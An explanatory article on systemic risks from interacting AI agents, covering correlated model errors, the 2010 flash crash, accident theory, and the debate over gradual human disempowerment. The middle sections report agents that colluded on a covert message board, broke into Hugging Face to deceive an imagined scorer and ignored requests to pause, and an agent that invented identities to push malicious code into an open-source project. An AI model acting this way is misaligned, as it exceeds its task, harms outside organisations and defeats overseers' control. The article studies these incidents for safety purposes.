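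*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, where 1 would be a perfect match. This seems to be a closer match than Kim and colleagues found, but the wrong answers they counted are better evidence of a shared blind spot. Two cautious forecasters who answer "50 per cent" to every question have perfectly correlated errors even if they share no blind spot, because they are both off by the same amount each time.

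Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If each firm had ranked applicants by lottery, about 0.3 per cent would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were probably a poor fit, and 20 careful human recruiters might have turned them down too. But an applicant whom all the models wrongly reject gets no interview, even if each firm makes good decisions on average.

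*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated markets in which language models replaced ordinary trading programs. Adding more language models brought the market closer to the correct outcome built into the simulation. But more capable models also acted more alike, which can make a market unstable. A firm that chose the most accurate model would be making a good decision for itself but adding to a risk that all the firms share.

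Shared mistakes are especially dangerous in oversight. An AI judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, suggests treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. It also recommends adding checks of a different kind, such as fixed rules or human review. Adding a model from a second AI company is a weaker safeguard, according to Kim and colleagues' findings.

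### Five seconds that stopped a crash

A remedy can also change the connections between agents without changing the agents. The best-documented example comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the crash.

Share indices had already fallen more than 4 per cent that day. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The price of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

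High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them. With few other buyers left, they passed the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, which made the company's program sell faster. In four and a half minutes, the price fell by more than 5 per cent.

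At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered.

The pause ended the fall in the E-Mini, but the disruption had already spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had set their own programs to stop if prices moved too sharply. The stops protected each firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. More than 20,000 trades, which the exchanges later cancelled, went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level minutes earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3 p.m.

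People still disagree about the cause. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and argued that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. The five-second pause worked even though no one knew whose program was to blame, which is useful when a failure happens in minutes but takes years to investigate.

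### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation of such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He asked whether a system's parts can affect each other in ways that nobody expects, and whether the system has *tight coupling*, meaning that each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack and no easy way to stop or take another route. A nuclear reactor has tight coupling, while a post office has loose coupling because a letter can wait while someone sorts out a problem.

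Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. Two small faults will combine in an unexpected way, and the effects will spread before anyone understands them. He also distrusted safety devices, because each one adds parts that can interact. The trading firms' automatic stops are an example of what worried him, but the exchange's pause loosened the coupling for everyone at once.

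Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, responded by studying *high-reliability organisations*. These organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, do dangerous, tightly coupled work with very few serious accidents. Their staff train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes without fear of punishment.

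Perrow thought an organisation could not meet both demands of such systems, because tight coupling requires strict central control while unexpected problems require people on the spot to use their judgement. The Berkeley researchers found that aircraft carriers switch between the two. Officers give the orders in routine operations, but even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can stop a landing. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses and judged that Perrow's view fitted the record better.

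Both views apply to AI agents, but in different settings. A hospital or a bank can run its own agents the way a carrier runs its deck, with trained staff who have the authority to stop a process. When agents belong to rival firms, nobody has authority over all of them, and the firms have no shared duty to report mistakes. Perrow's pessimism seems more justified there. Speed also limits what people can do. A sailor can see a plane coming, but nobody could have intervened by hand during the 14 seconds of frantic trading in 2010. For systems that fast, someone has to build in a pause beforehand and decide what will trigger it.

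### Has either framework predicted anything?

Some researchers want a common vocabulary for failures of this kind. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, propose the *emergent systemic risk horizon*, the boundary beyond which a group of interacting models becomes unstable even though each model remains aligned. They expect its position to depend on three things:

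| Factor | What it means | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction topology | Who communicates with and influences whom | How long an error takes to reach half the agents |
| Cognitive opacity | How hard it is to follow the agents' reasoning and messages | The share of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the logs |
| Objective divergence | How far the agents' goals drift apart | The gap between the original goals and later behaviour |

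On this account, trouble starts in exchanges among two to five agents, spreads through groups of dozens or hundreds, and finally affects the whole system. After a certain point, correcting individual agents no longer helps.

The framework doesn't yet specify what combination of the three factors would put a system past the horizon, so it makes no predictions that an observation could show to be wrong. Bisconti and colleagues call it preliminary and say that experiments will follow. Pierucci and colleagues, several of whom worked on the first paper, have since developed its proposals for governing groups of agents, also in conceptual form. A companion paper tests those proposals on simulated sellers that collude, which could show that a remedy works but not where the horizon is.

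Existing results also suggest that a single boundary may be too simple. Bisconti and colleagues list dense connections among the conditions for the most severe failures, but note that sparse connections make it harder for a group to correct itself. Passaro and colleagues found that, with most models, a small committed group had more difficulty converting a population when every agent could meet every other than when there were fewer connections. Dense connections can therefore make a planted error spread faster and an established convention harder to overturn, so a group could be past the boundary for one kind of failure and well short of it for another.

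*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, introduces Agentology, a notation for drawing systems of interacting AI. It uses the notation to illustrate risks in two invented scenarios. In one, trading agents in an electricity network might follow one another or collude. In the other, agents in a welfare system might begin to score citizens without anyone deciding that they should.

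A diagram can show connections that a list of agents leaves out. Suppose 100,000 homes have agents that charge the family car when electricity is cheapest. The agents don't communicate with each other, so on a list they would look like separate, harmless programs. A diagram would show that they all respond to the same price and that their charging affects that price in turn. If they all start charging at seven kilowatts when the price drops at 2 a.m., demand jumps by 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large generator at a power station.

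But someone has to know about the connection to draw it. Darius and colleagues call their method exploratory and built the scenarios to identify risks. Nobody has used the diagrams to forecast an event that later happened, and a drawing without numbers can't show whether the jump in demand would cause a blackout. It can still help people decide where to measure.

A fair test of either framework would use a group of agents that a firm plans to enlarge. Researchers would measure the proposed indicators while the group is small and publish a forecast of the size at which errors will start to spread. They would then compare the forecast with what happens as the firm enlarges the group.

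### How far to trust the models

These forecasts are hardest to make near the threshold between safety and danger, where they matter most. In the summaries example, the firm is safe at an acceptance rate of 24 per cent and in serious danger at 26 per cent. To measure the rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, it would have to observe about 7,200 handovers, whereas Niu and colleagues measured their acceptance rate on 36 tasks. The firm would also have to repeat the measurement whenever the model, the instructions or the type of error changed.

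The results also depend on assumptions that look like minor details. The formula $R = 4a$ assumes that a message sent to four agents is as persuasive to each as a message sent to one. Niu and colleagues show that if senders instead divide a fixed amount of influence among their recipients, extra connections no longer make it easier for an error to start spreading. Each assumption is reasonable for some systems, but the same network can be safe under one and dangerous under the other. The structure itself can also change, as it did in the flash crash, when buyers disappeared from the share market just as they were needed.

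Real failures would help settle which assumptions are right, but few are public. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the Gradient Institute report behind its explainer, said that little data existed on how agent systems fail in practice, and that most companies would not publicise their failures because they had reputations to protect.

The human part of the system is the hardest to model. Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate voters, customers or employees, because simulated people are cheap and don't tire. But the naming game suggests that language models are unreliable substitutes for people. The share of agents needed to overturn a convention varied so much between models that the choice of model would determine the result.

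A simulation that uses language models may also reproduce a famous result from their training data without showing how people would behave in a new situation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Flint Ashery and colleagues tried it informally with language models in 2024, and most models attributed their choices to the published literature. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that isn't in any model's training data, but researchers would also have to run it with real people before they could trust the simulation.

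## What have real incidents and workplaces shown so far?

Two organisations have published detailed accounts of how AI agents misbehaved in their tests in July 2026. Researchers have also begun to measure how human checking changes when AI does most of the work. Parts of the gradual scenarios can therefore be compared with real events.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI published its own findings and let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' records for six days. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it agreed the questions with them in advance and could remove non-public information from their report.

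The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to obtain a secret code by using a particular weakness in a program. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

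OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep each one isolated, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. One agent that was stuck on an impossible task noticed traces of other agents in the store, found that it could leave text there, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

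Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the secret codes without solving the tasks. They had also read the research paper about the test and believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, hoping Hugging Face held information about how it worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that deceiving the scorer was the main motive, ahead of stealing answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. An AI system classified the agents, and the researchers had no time to check the results carefully.

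The agents carried out a real break-in because they expected a scorer that didn't exist. OpenAI's scorer checked only the code, so they could have passed by submitting the codes they already had. The incident is an extreme case of reward hacking.

### What the group added

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another objected to harming a real company, then went ahead after a third agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

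Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined the attack. Most agents on the board were already stuck and looking for ways to cheat, so this isn't an estimate of how often agents in general would join. The 700 attackers were also a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

The agents divided up the work and developed rules for asking others to wait and for vetoing a plan. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to collect information for the rest. Coordination sometimes failed, and agents interfered with one another's work or ignored requests to pause.

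Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that one agent of similar ability could not have, even with a very long time to work. This partly supports the idea of a patchwork, in which many limited agents together have an ability that none has alone. But about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They gained by sharing discoveries and working in parallel, whereas the patchwork scenario involves specialists with different skills.

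The board also resembled one of Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, because removing any one agent would probably have made little difference. Agents had built an earlier board in May, which OpenAI accidentally erased in early July while repairing the store. After the tests resumed, agents built two more within about a day, and the founder of the larger one didn't know about the other. It is less clear that agents running on a different model would have built them too. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training models to work in teams, and it had trained this research model while the earlier board existed.

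### What the human operators missed

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening before the attack. The table follows its technical report and its public summary.

| Date | Sign of trouble | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
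| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents that were passing messages during an ExploitGym test | The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked the software store offline, and another alert followed | OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the agents' access and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
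| 19–20 July | A further alert revealed agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected the two incidents |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in, locked the agents out and announced the incident before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Axios based this on OpenAI's own report, and the questions agreed for Wijk and colleagues did not cover how well OpenAI had responded. The account of the human errors therefore depends on the company that made them, although a company has little reason to invent warnings that it ignored.

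OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff let the test continue in June. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so traffic that looked like hacking may not have seemed unusual to them. The larger problem was that the staff who answered the June alert had linked it to a message board, but the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later didn't grasp that the board existed or why it mattered.

OpenAI monitors the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it didn't in these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour.

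The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could and found errors that they had missed for some time, but they say they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent. They couldn't rule out that the agents had deceived them, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

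Christiano's stories describe people who rely on AI to inspect AI because they can no longer do it themselves. In this case, people were limited mostly by time. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but six days was far too short for people to read everything.

### How common were unsanctioned actions?

In late July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge for AI agents 122 times on a simulated network, using seven models. It deliberately gave the agents access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. The table breaks the counts down by model.

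| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

Most runs went as AISI intended, and the rate of misbehaviour depended heavily on the model. The five other models had no incidents, but they averaged only about nine runs each, so this is weak evidence that they don't misbehave. A model that misbehaved in one run out of ten on average would still have a 39 per cent chance of completing nine runs without an incident. The 19 actions weren't independent, since most belonged to one long effort by a single agent.

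That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, a program whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

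An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Unplanned cooperation between agents appeared at two organisations in the same month, though it involved far fewer agents at AISI.

AISI found no evidence of lasting harm in the real world. It doesn't know how often agents would behave like this elsewhere, or to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. Some of its instructions wrongly led agents to think the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

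### What happens to human checking when output doubles?

The maintainer who refused the malicious code had time to look at it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where time for such checks was becoming scarce. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before it becomes part of the product.

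He and colleagues analyzed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly output rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI didn't necessarily cause the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI and adjusted for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI adoption was linked to 1.46 times as much output.

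The extra output looked like real work, because the typical pull request got larger and developers added features and fixed faults as well as doing routine maintenance. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI software rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a person commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. The table applies these shares to a company that starts with 100 pull requests a month.

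| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person commented on it | 39 | 65 |
| Nobody reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People did more checking in total, yet nine times as many changes went through without any human review. The two freight firms in the game each chose to drop their check-ins, but here checking fell behind because the work grew faster than the number of people available to check it. The company's chosen measure of success included the extra output but did not reflect the change in who was checking it.

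### What the quality figures can show

The company accepted 85 per cent of pull requests, close to the 91 per cent it accepted before. The share of *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. At first sight, code quality seems to have held up with less human checking.

The acceptance rate says little about this, because reviewers who look less closely will accept more. Reverts are more informative, since careless checking should let through more faults that someone later has to undo. But a revert happens only if someone notices the fault:

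$$\text{share reverted} = \text{share with a serious fault} \times \text{share of those faults that someone notices}$$

Suppose 4 per cent of changes have a serious fault and people notice half of these. The company then reverts 2 per cent of its changes. If faults double to 8 per cent while people notice only a quarter of them, it still reverts 2 per cent. The city in the police example had the same problem, because its figure for reported crime could fall even as crime rose.

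He and colleagues also found that, in the two weeks after the company accepted an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. The researchers call the link between the changes suggestive because they couldn't see which files each one affected. They read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss some defects, service failures and how hard the code is to maintain.

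The figures are equally consistent with a less worrying explanation, in which many of the old reviews were a formality and AI reviewers catch most of what people used to catch. But AI reviewers may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code, as Kim and colleagues' work on correlated errors suggests. To find out, experienced engineers could re-examine a random sample of accepted changes from before and after the goal, without knowing which period each came from.

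The data come from one company, which gave its engineers unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues treat the gain in output as an upper bound. Other evidence suggests that the pressure on reviewers is widespread. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 developers, and 77.8 per cent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, though only 57.7 per cent called the increase moderate or significant. These are the developers' impressions, so they don't show how much the load grew.

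*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI help were closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little responsibility for the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. Projects normally take longer over newcomers' changes and check them more closely, because newcomers know the code less well. The agent in AISI's test was also an outsider proposing a change, and it might have met less resistance in a project with habits like these.

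### Over-reliance and loss of skill

More work for reviewers can also lead to *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI system's advice more often than its accuracy justifies, and *deskilling*, which means losing an ability through lack of practice. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviewed research from fields including medicine, journalism and defence, and sorted the ways teams of people and AI go wrong into six groups.

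| Group of risks | What it means | How it can feed the others |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | People rely on AI too much, or reject it after one visible mistake | Accepting advice without checking leaves less practice in judging it |
| Mental burden | Checking, warnings and explanations use up attention | Tired people take shortcuts and trust the AI too readily |
| Unclear responsibility | Nobody knows who owns a decision | People defer to the system and feel less able to object |
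| Loss of ability | People forget how to do or judge the work | They depend on AI more and notice fewer errors |
| Conflicting goals | The AI pursues efficiency or another measure at the expense of people's values | People gradually adopt the AI's standards |
| Anxiety and stress | People fear for their jobs or struggle to keep up | Overwhelmed workers delegate even more |

Some of these links form a loop. For example, a doctor with too many AI reports to check might start approving them without reading the scans. After a year she is slower at reading scans herself, so checking takes more effort and she approves even more reports unread. This can happen without anyone deciding that her judgement no longer matters. The hospital would discover how much skill it had lost if it switched the AI off.

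The groups also point out that detailed explanations of each recommendation, which are supposed to help people catch mistakes, can backfire. The explanations give people more to read, and overloaded people may respond by trusting the system. Forcing people to think before they accept advice might preserve their skills, but it adds to their workload and frustration.

Ahmed and colleagues report no new measurements, and they say the strength and direction of these links are largely untested. Much of the research they reviewed comes from short laboratory studies, while skills may take months or years to fade. Their review therefore makes the loop plausible but doesn't show how common it is or how fast it happens.

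Data from He and colleagues fits the first step, because reviewers had twice as much work and approved more of it without comment. The data doesn't show whether the reviewers were tired, justifiably trusted the code or had lost the ability to judge it. Earlier research on programmers is also mixed. He and colleagues cite work in which continued reliance on AI eroded developers' ability to check its output, and a controlled experiment in which developers who later worked on code written with AI help had no more trouble than those who worked on code written without it.

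### How well the evidence fits the gradual scenarios

The incidents support some parts of the scenarios much better than others:

| Part of the scenarios | What supports it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursues a score at the expense of the real goal | OpenAI's agents broke into a company to deceive an imagined scorer | Whether AI could keep such behaviour hidden for years |
| Agents together do what one agent could not | About 700 agents shared discoveries and divided up an attack | Whether agents with different owners would do the same |
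| People lose oversight as AI does more | Human review thinned at one company, and investigators relied on AI to read records | Whether serious faults increased, and whether people lost skills |
| Competition removes people from decisions | An executive's goal doubled the load on reviewers | Whether rivals forced the company's hand |
| Institutions neglect people they no longer need | Nothing in these cases | The whole step |
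| Damage spreads until society can't recover | Nothing in these cases | The whole step |

Unlike the agents in most gradual scenarios, the Hugging Face agents were capable general models working on hard hacking tasks, and OpenAI had turned off protections that it uses in its products. When OpenAI later added its usual ChatGPT instructions and software around the model, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in a test based on ExploitGym. The agents also broke their instructions, so the incident can't show whether obedient agents would cause the harm described in the production web scenario, which comes from companies that give their owners what they want.

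The incident shows that giving a general model a narrow role is a weak way to limit what it does. OpenAI had assigned each agent one task and meant to keep it from contacting the others. Contrary to Drexler's hopes for bounded systems, the agents collected passwords, recruited helpers and took over tasks from agents whose time was running out.

The software company's case is less dramatic but closer to the gradual scenarios. Its AI tools did roughly what their users asked, and people checked less because of a target that an executive had openly set. He and his colleagues found no harm, and people still reviewed two thirds of the changes. Their study covers less than a year after he set the target, so it can't show whether human review will keep falling or settle at a lower level.

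Reversing course may also be harder for the software company than it was for OpenAI. In response to the incident, OpenAI shut down its research model, an internal prototype that customers didn't use. Its wider response still delayed other research. By April 2026, the software company relied on AI for about nine out of ten changes to its product. The study doesn't test whether its engineers could keep the product running without the AI tools, or how long they would need to relearn the work.

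## Would it be enough for every agent to do what its user wants?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face went far beyond what anyone had asked of them, and better single-agent alignment should prevent attacks of that kind. Researchers have argued since 2021 over whether it would also prevent slower failures, in which companies and governments serve people's interests less and less even though every agent follows its instructions.

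The two freight firms each lost a third of their profit even though their agents were obedient. The example shows that obedient agents can leave their users worse off, but the dispute is about whether a world of such agents could cause a permanent loss for almost everyone.

### What would an obedient chief executive do?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, raised the objection in the discussion below Critch's post on the production web. She thought the automated companies in his story had stopped serving their owners, which is ordinary misalignment.

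Christiano argued that competition forces companies to produce and invest, which an aligned company would do as well as any other, but doesn't determine who receives the proceeds. He made the objection more concrete by asking Critch to describe the decisions that an aligned automated chief executive makes as its company stops benefiting people. Christiano thought it should pay shareholders when they ask for their money, tell the board when the situation looks dangerous, and, when drinking water runs short, put as much effort into securing it as into building a factory. He couldn't find where in the story it would do anything else.

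Critch's answer was that boards would give up control themselves. At first, regular meetings with the board keep the AI chief executive's decisions close to what the board wants. The board then sees that the meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to manage without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but nobody negotiates an agreement. Critch calls this a failure of bargaining between the boards.

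He also treats alignment as a matter of degree. Suppose a board would accept 99.99 per cent of its machine's decisions. The chance that it would accept 10,000 in a row is

$$0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 37\%.$$

Small errors can therefore make a big difference, but they don't necessarily make things keep getting worse. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, and a board can reverse many of them. Critch's ending requires small errors that all favour production and that nobody can correct later.

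Christiano replied that a machine is clearly misaligned if it keeps its owner content from day to day while moving further and further from what the owner wants. He seems right about the end of Critch's story. A board that cancels its meetings has not agreed to let the shareholders die of thirst, so a machine that acts as if it had is not serving them. Critch's account is stronger for the earlier stages, when boards knowingly give up a little control each year to keep up with rivals.

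### Could the agents make the deal?

Kosoy argued that aligned AI might solve the bargaining problem too. The owner of an obedient system can ask it to design one that is good at cooperation, even if it isn't good at cooperation itself. An obedient system might also have a reason to make itself more cooperative, if it sees a small chance that its rivals will do the same. She considered this plausible and said it needed more research.

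In the freight example, A's agent could offer B's agent a deal in which both firms keep their check-ins and open their records to prove it. Each agent would recommend the deal because it serves its own firm. But the deal would have to be legal, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle to a bargain between boards. A regulator might find it hard to tell a pact to slow down from a pact to keep prices high.

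Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that only a few parties would have to agree. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than 40 trillion dollars of the world's output of over 130 trillion, and China produced more than 14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than the prospect of human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders would learn that an uncontrolled race could kill them and everyone they know. Shulman therefore expected them to behave as they have with nuclear weapons, which they have avoided using on one another, rather than as they have with climate change, where each country would like the others to pay.

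This is a strong reply to the production web scenario, in which everyone dies. It is a weaker reply to a slow loss of influence, because leaders would have no date on which to expect disaster. A minister who hands one more decision to AI this year is in much the same position as a government that puts off cutting emissions.

Critch put the chance that a race between cultures ends in human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3 per cent, but did not derive either figure from a model. Shulman thought that aligning individual agents reasonably well would remove most of the risk.

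Another participant tried to construct a scenario in which a flash war starts even though no AI disobeys. Leaders wrongly believe that their AI is good at military bargaining. The AI believes this too and sincerely recommends threatening automatic retaliation, which a crisis then triggers. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems that couldn't forecast the result. The reply was that people might see an AI outperform them in many fields and assume it was equally good in this one. Answers in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark were unstable, which makes that mistake easy to imagine.

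### What does it cost to look after people?

Both sides accept that competition rewards whoever sacrifices least, but they disagree about how much an owner has to sacrifice to keep people safe and in charge.

Imagine two groups that start with equal capital and earn 10 per cent a year on it. One reinvests everything. The other spends a share $c$ of its returns on people, and reinvests the rest. After $t$ years, the second group holds

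$$\frac{(1 + 0.1(1-c))^t}{(1 + 0.1(1-c))^t + 1.1^t}$$

of their combined capital. After 50 years, the group that reinvests everything has 117 times what it started with. The table shows how the other group does.

| Share of returns spent on people | Its capital, compared with the start | Its share of the two groups' capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 112 times | 49% |
| 5% | 93 times | 44% |
| 20% | 47 times | 29% |
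| 50% | 11 times | 9% |

Christiano expects the actual cost to be near the top of the table. In his example, someone who saves 95 per cent in an economy that saves 99 per cent loses about half of their share by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. The formula above gives a loss of only about 30 per cent, which makes his point stronger than he claimed. Taxes already move more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

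The cost of keeping people alive also looks small. In a 2025 discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone would cost around 1 per cent of world output. Someone replied that maintaining people's current living standards would take nearly all of today's output. That share would shrink quickly if AI made the economy many times larger.

Critch worries more about people slowing companies down than about what they consume. If human review cut a company's return from 10 to 5 per cent, that would have the same effect as spending half of its returns, and its share would fall to 9 per cent. An owner who could fully trust the AI wouldn't need the review. Christiano's low costs therefore depend on alignment working and on owners having good reason to believe it does. In the 2025 discussion, one defender of the gradual account expected this assurance to stay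 very expensive even if alignment became easy, and thought the firms that skipped it would win.

Greenblatt tested the point with two AI companies. Company A is happy for its AI systems to end up with all the power, while B wants its people to keep it. Either company may be ahead by up to three months, with every lead equally likely, and the leader takes everything. If alignment is already solved, B's AI can compete just as hard as A's and leave the decision about what to do with the winnings to people, so B wins about half the time. Now suppose alignment isn't solved, and B spends a month on it with an even chance of success. B then needs a lead of more than one month, which it has in two cases out of six:

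$$\tfrac{2}{6} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

B's chance drops from a half to a sixth. Greenblatt sees this as an alignment failure made worse by a race, not as gradual disempowerment. He also thinks B takes this loss only once, whereas he understood his opponent to believe that the loss never ends.

Over a long period, that difference matters more than the size of the cost. In the example with two groups, a group that lost one whole year of growth would be left with 48 per cent for ever. A group that spent only 5 per cent of its returns on people every year would fall to 9 per cent after 500 years.

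Critch also expected human-minded groups to lose because he thought the parts of rival cultures that cared only about production would cooperate more easily than the cultures themselves could, since simple goals are easier to agree on. Christiano questioned this. He argued that an American manufacturer would lose money if it gave its methods to a Chinese competitor, and that companies maximising their own profit don't share a goal of maximising production. Critch replied that two automated companies might still strike deals that benefited both, such as charging each other less. This explains why they would trade with each other, but not why they would stop paying their owners.

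### Nobody in charge, or a few people in charge?

The argument resumed after Kulveit and colleagues set out their six claims. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson argued that the convincing versions of their story either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. He accepted that people could lose their wages, but not that they would all lose their income:

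- **If AI systems earn nothing,** all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI can invest the money for them.
- **If AI systems earn wages,** developers can copy them cheaply, so competition pushes the wages down to the cost of running the systems, which leaves nothing to save.
- **If AI systems still earn more than that,** governments can tax the income at over 50 per cent and give it to people.

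One critic replied that the second step would also prove that companies never grow, since competition should push their revenue down to their costs. In practice, some companies earn more than their costs, reinvest the profit and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson accepted that AI wages wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, but expected them to come close.

He asked how the people at the top could lose power. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and by his count only dozens of people control them. If alignment works, each of these people can ask a truthful and extremely capable AI adviser where current policy is heading. He guessed that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The factor of ten is a personal judgement from a post he described as very rough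 notes, written after a couple of days with the paper.

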